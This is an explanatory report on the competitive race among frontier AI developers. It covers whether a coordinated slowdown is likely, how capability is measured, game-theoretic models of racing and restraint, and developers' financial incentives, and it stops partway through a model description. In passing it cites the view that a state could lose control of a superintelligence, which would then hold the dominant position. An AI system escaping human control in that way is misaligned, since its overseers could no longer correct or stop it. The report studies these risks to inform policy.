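# An uninterrupted AI race: how likely it is and how fast AI would advance

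## What an uninterrupted race is and what would interrupt it

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence models. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said the work should slow down, and by the start of December two of the companies had slowed some of their own training, but no common limit was in force. One forecast is that the leading developers will keep competing at full speed, without agreeing to a slowdown or having governments impose one on all of them, and that AI capabilities will grow very fast as a result.

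Nobody can score that forecast as it stands. Two people could watch the same events through 2027 and disagree about whether the race had stopped if one counts a single company's pause and the other counts only a law.

### The companies in the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies usually named are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba some distance behind. Observers disagree about how many are at the frontier. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to the four biggest labs. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, sees Anthropic and OpenAI dominating and thinks the others will struggle to catch up. Microsoft and Amazon also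 train models, but Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that the chief executives of both have said publicly that they would accept others taking the lead.

A forecast about "the leading developers" can be true or false depending on which developers count as leading. One workable rule is based on a developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to match its current best model. Under this rule, a frontier developer is leading if it could match the best existing model within six months. Six months is a convention, and four or nine might also be reasonable. But forecasters have to choose the figure before the events happen, because otherwise anyone could rescue a failed forecast by changing which developers count.

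### How a developer makes a model

Work on a new model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. This stage takes the most time and money, and it gives the model its basic capabilities. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, software scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The developer's staff then use the model internally, including to write code and run experiments for its successor. The developer releases the model to customers last, sometimes months later.

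A slowdown can happen at any of these stages. A developer can postpone a pretraining run, suspend reinforcement learning, or keep a finished model away from its own researchers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to waiting 14 days before any new model helps with capabilities research, and wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to take part in AI research.

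A rule that only delays release does not interrupt the race. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, longer safety testing before release does not slow capability progress, because the developer keeps building in the meantime. That seems right, since a model that the public cannot yet use may already be helping to train the next one.

### Compute, efficiency and two yardsticks

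Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. More compute generally yields a more capable model, which makes it an attractive trigger for regulation. It is an imperfect proxy, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that some high-compute models pose little concern, while some low-compute models could pose a great deal.

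Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, rises as methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a certain capability, a developer can use the same chips to train what would previously have taken twice as many. A fixed cap on compute therefore slows progress without stopping it, since each improvement in methods raises the capability developers can reach under the cap.

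The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few models have taken every benchmark, so the method uses the scores of models that took the same two benchmarks to estimate which is harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In the usual form of this statistical method, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of one half. The formula depends on *C* and *D* only through their difference, so the zero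 point of the scale is arbitrary.

The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Requiring a higher success rate, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

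Neither measure has evenly spaced units. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* goes further and treats the roughly straight ECI line and the exponential time-horizon curve as the same progress plotted on two different scales, with no way to tell which scale is correct. A claim that progress "doubled" or "halved" is thus meaningful only for a named measure, and even then it should be interpreted with care.

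### The definition and its neighbours

An uninterrupted race is a period in which frontier developers compete and no common limit binds the leading ones.

"Common" means that the limit covers every leading developer. "Binds" means that a developer cannot drop the limit at will, because breaking a law brings a penalty and breaking an agreement releases the other parties, provided they can find out. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping to a limit. An endorsement is not binding, so the four labs that Berkowitz described as backing a slower pace in September 2026 were still free to set their own pace afterward. A "limit" has to restrain the growth of capability. Rules on disclosure, or on outside evaluators inside the companies, may make a later limit enforceable, but they do not themselves slow that growth.

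An uninterrupted race ends with a coordinated slowdown, which is a reduction in the speed of capability growth that binds all the leading developers, by agreement or by law. The reduction is measured against the speed they would otherwise have reached, not against last year's speed. A ceiling on capability can interrupt the race just as a speed limit can. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. If all the leading developers had accepted such a ceiling, the interruption would begin when a developer first reached it, not when they signed, because the ceiling would slow nobody until then.

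A unilateral pause is a halt or delay that one developer adopts while its rivals stay free to continue. If two developers pause in the same month, each for its own reasons, those are still two unilateral pauses. Much of the public argument does not distinguish unilateral pauses from coordinated ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason to oppose a pause that leaves those states out, but a weak reason to oppose one that includes them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted Amodei to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that covered all the relevant parties.

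Pacing means deliberately advancing more slowly than possible, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Others use the word more broadly. AI Futures Project includes a temporary full pause among its options for pacing. Under its proposal, regulators would require developers to spend, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for advancing capabilities. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the same rule into a pause.

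Advocates of pacing also differ widely on how much to slow AI progress. Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, whereas *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes that as much progress as occurred in 2025 should take five to ten years.

Pacing describes how much speed developers give up, and whether the race continues depends on which developers slow down. If only one company paces itself, the race continues. OpenAI used the word in this sense in August 2026 for its own pause. Pacing under a limit that binds every leading developer is a coordinated slowdown.

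Progress can also slow because chips, electricity or money run short, or because the known methods stop producing improvements. The developers are then still going as fast as they can, though from outside this may look much like restraint. When companies held models back in the summer of 2026, Siegler listed several possible explanations, including runaway spending before a stock-market listing, a lack of compute, and real alarm at what the models were doing. To apply the definition, an observer doesn't have to decide between these explanations, only whether a common limit is in force.

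### Two forecasts, and what "probable" means

Whether the race continues and how fast capabilities grow if it does are separate forecasts, though people often confuse them. Somebody can be right about the race and wrong about the speed, for instance if competition stays fierce while better methods become harder to find.

The two are connected, however. Amodei's first reason for pacing was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so rapid growth may itself lead to a limit. How much effect a limit would have depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. AI Futures Project says its cap on the models used for research would have the most effect if that process is fast and would change little if it is slow. A forecast of how much AI will advance by a given date should therefore state that it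 assumes no common limit.

Calling the uninterrupted race "the most probable course" is also a weaker claim than calling it "more likely than not". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four courses: an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project to build advanced AI first, a "light-touch" world much like the present one, and a stand-off in which states deter each other's projects by threatening sabotage. Suppose, with invented figures, that light-touch has a probability of 40%, the national project 25%, the stand-off 20% and the halt 15%. Light-touch is then the most probable of the four, but it will probably not happen. The ranking also depends on how the alternatives are divided. If the other three are combined into "governments step in", that course leads with 60%. "More likely than not" avoids this problem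 because it compares the race with all the alternatives together.

A probability that the race stays uninterrupted needs an end date. If there is a 2% chance that a common limit arrives in any month before one exists, the probability that the race is still uninterrupted after *n* months is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 78% after one year, 48% after three and 9% after ten. A forecaster with this one belief could therefore call an uninterrupted race "very likely", "about even" or "very unlikely", depending on an end date they may never have mentioned. The institute's researchers knew of no credible account of how a light-touch world stays stable in the long run, but one can agree with them and still expect the race to run uninterrupted to the end of 2027.

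### Five test cases

*One developer stops for eleven days while its rivals continue.* This is a unilateral pause, so the race is uninterrupted. The same would be true of a pause of any length, although after eleven months the developer might have dropped out of the leading group.

*All the developers slow down because chips run short.* The race is still uninterrupted, but capabilities grow slowly. Someone who forecast an uninterrupted race would be right about that but wrong to have inferred rapid progress from it. The race would be interrupted if governments withheld chips from every leading developer in order to slow them, because the shortage would then be a common limit with the force of law.

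*A law binds every US developer and no Chinese one.* ChinaTalk cites an estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, and would add two more because American companies keep their best models in-house for longer. On those figures, no Chinese company is a leading developer under the six-month rule, so the law binds all the leading developers and counts as a coordinated slowdown. The margin is thin, however. If a Chinese developer came within six months of the best American model, the law would no longer count as a coordinated slowdown, and the race would be on again even with the law still in force. ChinaTalk doubts that this would happen quickly, since Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

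If two of the five leading developers accept a limit, the race is still uninterrupted, even if they have signed a contract that a court would enforce. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The two that signed would still face that pressure, because each would still have three rivals that are not bound by the limit.

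*All accept a limit, yet AI assistance makes progress faster than the year before.* This is a coordinated slowdown, and it interrupts the race. Suppose capability rose by 10 points on some index last year and would have risen by 30 this year with AI doing much of the research, but the limit held it to 18. Progress sped up, even though the limit took away 12 points. Nobody can observe the 30 points, so an observer has to look at what the developers gave up: training runs they postponed, chips they turned over to customers, and new models they kept out of their own research. If they gave up nothing, the limit is not constraining them and the race continues. Amodei expects pacing to look much like this case, and warned in September that "progress will still seem fast".

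## Why each developer has reason to keep going

AI developers can all continue at full speed even if they would all prefer to slow down together. The argument for continuing is that being first to build the most capable AI is worth much more than being second. A developer that slows down alone gives up its lead, and it can't trust the others to slow down too.

### The argument as a game

Suppose there are only two developers, and each decides whether to race or slow down without knowing what the other will do. In this invented example, a developer's payoff is 5 if it races while its rival slows, 3 if both slow, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows alone. In each cell below, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

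| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

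In this game, racing has the higher expected payoff whether or not a developer trusts its rival. If the rival slows with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing and 3*p* for slowing, a difference of 1 + *p*. That difference grows as the developer becomes more confident that its rival will slow. A developer that trusted its rival completely would still race, because it would expect a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

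Trust starts to matter if racing against a rival that has slowed is worth less than 3, the value of a joint slowdown. The argument depends heavily on the size of the prize for being first. It also assumes that developers choose only once, whereas real developers choose again every few months and can respond if they detect a rival cheating.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The two-player game assumes its payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models the danger of racing as a result of the competitors' choices. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and taking more slows it down.

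In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions have no effect on the outcome.

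The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That will seldom change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it can outweigh any difference in capability if they range from 0 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

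In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of precautions, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it is more likely to cause a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

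If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its level of precautions at *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also up to 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. At that level, it takes just enough risk that the runner-up would not gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

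With µ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility between teams raises the risk in every case. More teams also raise it, except that when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk because a weak team is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, information also raises the risk, and teams are safest when they know nothing about their own capability or their rivals'.

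Frontier developers seem closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's capabilities, since they publish benchmark scores and sell models that their rivals can test. In that case, a small margin makes the winner dangerous. With a hostility of 1, a leader whose margin is 0.1 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides the race and that every precaution slows a team down. If some safety work also improves the product, the pressure to skip it is weaker than the formulas imply. Unlike the two-player game, the model doesn't make racing inevitable. Two moderately hostile teams take full precautions if they know nothing about either team's capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility through joint projects, shared technology and mergers.

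### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play competing companies in a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest received 100 units, worth £2.

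A winner that had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Unlike in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, two Unsafe players earned more per round (2 units each) than two Safe players (1 unit each), so the setback risk was the only drawback of racing together. Over a nine-round race ending in a tie, two players who always chose Safe would have received 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could have expected about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Playing Safe together was therefore clearly better only in the two higher-risk groups.

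After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis the researchers devised afterwards. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 34% higher for each step they trailed. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe 50% of the time, that is a rise to 57%. One step is a fairly large gap, since a player has to choose Unsafe in two rounds while the rival chooses Safe to open it.

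This is weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. The result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate reverses, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rival's last move predicted choices much more reliably. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe. People in this experiment seem to have copied their rivals' moves more than they reacted to being ahead or behind.

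The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster caused by AI would also harm people outside the race. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds, while a company has a board, regulators and a reputation to consider, any of which could make it more or less cautious.

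### How large the leads are

If leads are so small that rivals catch up within months, being first is worth less than it would be in a winner-take-all race. But small leads also give each developer a reason not to slow down alone, because it would lose its place within months.

For the leading US developers, the evidence is mostly about how often the leader changes. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept market leadership in paid models for long. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a period of weaker models at Anthropic while OpenAI's Astra impressed users. This suggests that leads last months rather than years, but sales are an indirect measure because they also depend on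 price, marketing and the time of year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak reports. Chinese models are about seven months behind, according to an Epoch estimate that ChinaTalk cites. Rivals can match only what they can see or work out themselves, so the gaps between companies' best internal models are likely larger than the gaps between their released models.

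With leads this short, no single developer captures the whole market. According to Morningstar data, the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Customers apparently give a lot of routine work to cheap models and pay heavily for the best one.

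But having the best model earns a developer only a few months of high revenue, and it has to release the best model again to keep that revenue. Anthropic earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. If it stopped releasing models for six months while its rivals continued, every model it sold would be at least six months old. It would probably lose a good deal of revenue, though less than 80%, because many customers would stay with the newest Claude available.

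The prize could be much larger if AI systems begin to build their own successors, because a four-month lead might then grow instead of closing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Nobody has evidence that settles this, but developers act on how large they believe the prize is. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

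Beliefs matter in the same way between countries. Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American developer that believes China is racing will still see slowing down as losing. The seven-month gap gives that developer some room to slow down, but much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

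### Investors and revenue

Commercial pressure gives developers a reason to continue even if they have no view about superintelligence. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares, offered at $83 each, closed the first day just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

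Those investors were paying for growth. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation makes little sense unless revenue keeps rising quickly, and so far most of the revenue has come from new models.

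Anthropic's spending commitments may give it more reason to keep going than its shareholders do. It has agreed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion, a figure that probably includes contracts Anthropic could still cancel. One supplier is SpaceXAI, a competitor that makes Grok. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the cost of that deal at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Many of these costs are fixed, while customers pay according to how much they use. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

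Pacing is possible despite these bills. A developer that cut back on training could use the same chips to serve customers, which is close to what AI Futures Project wants regulators to require. Paying for the chips would become harder later, once customers started to prefer a rival's newer model.

Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". It warned too that its models might advance faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that capability could outpace safety.

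These warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's warning shows that it recognises the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but not that it expects safety measures to slow it down.

Amodei made the opposite promise on the day of the listing. He wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's ownership and finances make the promise more credible. The founders largely control the company through a special class of share, so outside shareholders cannot easily force a change of course. Anthropic could also afford a pause of some months. It had $131 billion on hand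 before the listing, by Mowshowitz's account. Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting effect of its own rising value, and its cash flow was positive.

Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators regardless, but will otherwise limit its pace only if the whole industry does. This can be consistent with Amodei's promise, because a company can refuse to release a model it thinks is unsafe and still be unwilling to advance more slowly than its rivals when it thinks its models are safe. Only slowing down in the second case would mean giving up its lead for the sake of safety work across the industry.

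Financial ties can also soften the competition. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models, so both make money if Claude does well. On the scale used in *Racing to the Precipice*, their hostility towards Anthropic is below 1, at least where profits are concerned.

### If winning leads to catastrophe

A developer that expects its AI to cause a catastrophe seems to gain nothing by winning. Rendall and colleagues make this objection about states, arguing that a country could win the race to superintelligence and then lose control of the AI, which would hold the dominant position instead of the country.

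The two-player game shows how far the objection applies. Suppose that whenever either developer races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both with a payoff of 0. Racing against a rival that slows is then worth 5(1 − *q*). This is less than the 3 from slowing if *q* exceeds 40%, so a developer that was sure its rival would slow would slow too. But if the rival races, racing is worth 1 − *q* and slowing is worth 0, so a developer that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing even if *q* is 90%.

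The main reply to the objection is that a developer that slows down alone does not prevent the catastrophe if somebody else goes on to cause it. Unlike the original game, this reply depends on distrust, because the developer's better choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. The reply also fails if a disaster is certain, because every choice except a joint slowdown is then worth nothing.

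Developers can also argue that they would be more careful winners than their rivals. A company that puts the risk at 50% if it wins and 70% if its rival wins has a reason to race even if it cares nothing for profit. Several companies can believe this about themselves at once, though they cannot all be right. Anthropic also argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to *Safer AI through more powerful models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times on a draft prospectus. On that view, a developer has to stay near the frontier to do safety work.

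All these replies assume that the rival would take the same risks whether or not anyone was chasing it, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives reason to doubt. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities and hostility is 0.5, a leader with a margin of 0.15 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 40% for a margin of 0.3. Teams in the model cannot choose their capability, but if the runner-up could drop back and double the margin in this way, its expected value from losing would rise from 0.15 to 0.3, so it would gain by doing so. The benefit disappears if a third team is close behind, because the leader then has to stay ahead of that team instead. Most frontier developers have several competitors within a few months of them, so one that dropped back alone would probably change the leader's behaviour very little.

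## When rivals would choose to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

In the one-shot game, Hassabis's answer would be a mistake, because a player does better by racing whatever the rival does. It can be the right answer if rivals face the same choice many times, or if racing is so dangerous that even the winner would have preferred a joint slowdown.

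### Playing the same game every month

Suppose two developers play the 5, 3, 1, 0 game every month. Each slows down until it discovers that the other has raced, then races forever. Call the payoff from racing against a rival that slows *T* (here 5), the payoff from joint restraint *R* (3) and the payoff from a joint race *P* (1). The discount factor *d* is the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, and *L* is the number of months it takes to discover cheating.

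A developer that keeps to the slowdown gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. One that cheats gets *T* for *L* months and *P* ever after, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *Pd*ᴸ]/(1 − *d*). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, restraint holds with a detection lag of six months, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but fails with a lag of seven, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48.

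A discount factor of 0.9 a month makes a payoff a year away worth only 28% of one today. Although that seems very impatient for a company, *d* also has to cover the chance that the game ends before the payoff arrives. Raising *d* to 0.95 extends the longest tolerable lag in detecting cheating to 13 months, while lowering it to 0.8 cuts the lag to three. A bigger prize for cheating also shortens the lag. With *d* at 0.9, raising *T* from 5 to 9 reduces it to two months.

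Verification helps by shortening the lag. If rivals learned about models only at release, a developer that trained a model in secret for four months and kept it in-house for three more would go undetected for seven months, which is one month too long in the example. Outside evaluators working at the company could report the training run much earlier.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every breach. If cheating has a probability *q* of being discovered each month, a cheater can expect a total of (5 + 9*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*), compared with 30 for keeping to the slowdown. A cheater gains nothing as long as *q* is at least 1/9, or about 11%, so inspectors could miss a breach in eight months out of nine. But the risk of discovery deters cheating only if the rival would respond by racing.

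If the condition holds, two developers that have both slowed down can keep doing so, but they may never start. If each expects the other to race, both will race every month, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

Restraint is harder with more developers. The inequality has to hold for each of them, so verification has to be quick enough for the most impatient or most tempted one. It also becomes more likely that some developer will abandon restraint for an unrelated reason, such as a new owner or a shortage of cash. If each developer has a 2% chance per month of doing so, the chance that restraint lasts a year is 62% with two developers and 30% with five.

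Restraint is possible in principle even with many players. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance a technology until they stop for good, and the risk of disaster never falls as the technology advances. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, and all know that the others are rational, they all stop by the time the danger reaches a certain level. The argument extends from two firms to any number, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and follow. With many firms, though, it is less likely that each will immediately see the others stop and trust them to act rationally.

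### When a leader and a laggard would both pause

The two developers have been equals so far, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. In the model, a winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, while one that raced has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts.

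A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state, so *C* = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its margin in capability and σ is technical uncertainty. A larger σ makes the outcome depend more on luck.

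A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by *e*ᴮ, where *B* = 0.15/σ. It therefore prefers to pause alongside its rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ)*q* − 1,

where *q* is now the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The laggard faces the higher *q*, so it needs a stronger fear of catastrophe before it will pause. The formula gives these minimum values of *C*:

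| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Margin (Δ) | Leader pauses if *C* is at least | Laggard pauses if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a margin of 0.1, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 2.8 to 1.7. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 1.2, because cutting corners then multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 2 instead of 4.5. A wider margin makes agreement harder. At a margin of 0.3, the leader would pause even if the laggard raced, but the laggard would race unless *C* was at least 3.9.

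These thresholds assume that the rival pauses. If two equally capable states have *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, each would pause while the other races only if *C* is at least 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a pause. In the model, if two states pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely, but more slowly. Under a real moratorium nobody would get superintelligence, so a leader that expected to win would probably need a much stronger reason to accept.

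The model also assumes that both states agree on *C*. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a laggard that trails by 0.1 and puts *C* at 2 will race, even if the leader puts it at 5 or higher. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Much of that evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and little of it shows how a laggard outside that group sees the risk.

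Disagreement about who is safer may be worse than disagreement about the size of the danger. A developer that expects to be more careful than its rival if it wins has an extra reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that this reason grows with the harm a catastrophe would do. The extra value of going first equals that harm multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of a safe outcome. Suppose a developer puts those chances at 90% for itself and 70% for its rival. A catastrophe that does 10 units of harm adds 2 to the value of going first, and one that does 20 adds 4. Fear of catastrophe makes this developer race harder, whereas in the model by Roussel and colleagues it makes states pause. The results differ because Tan's developers expect somebody to go ahead regardless, while the two states can choose to pause together.

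### When rivals see each other's progress late

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, the highest level of capability that current safety methods can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

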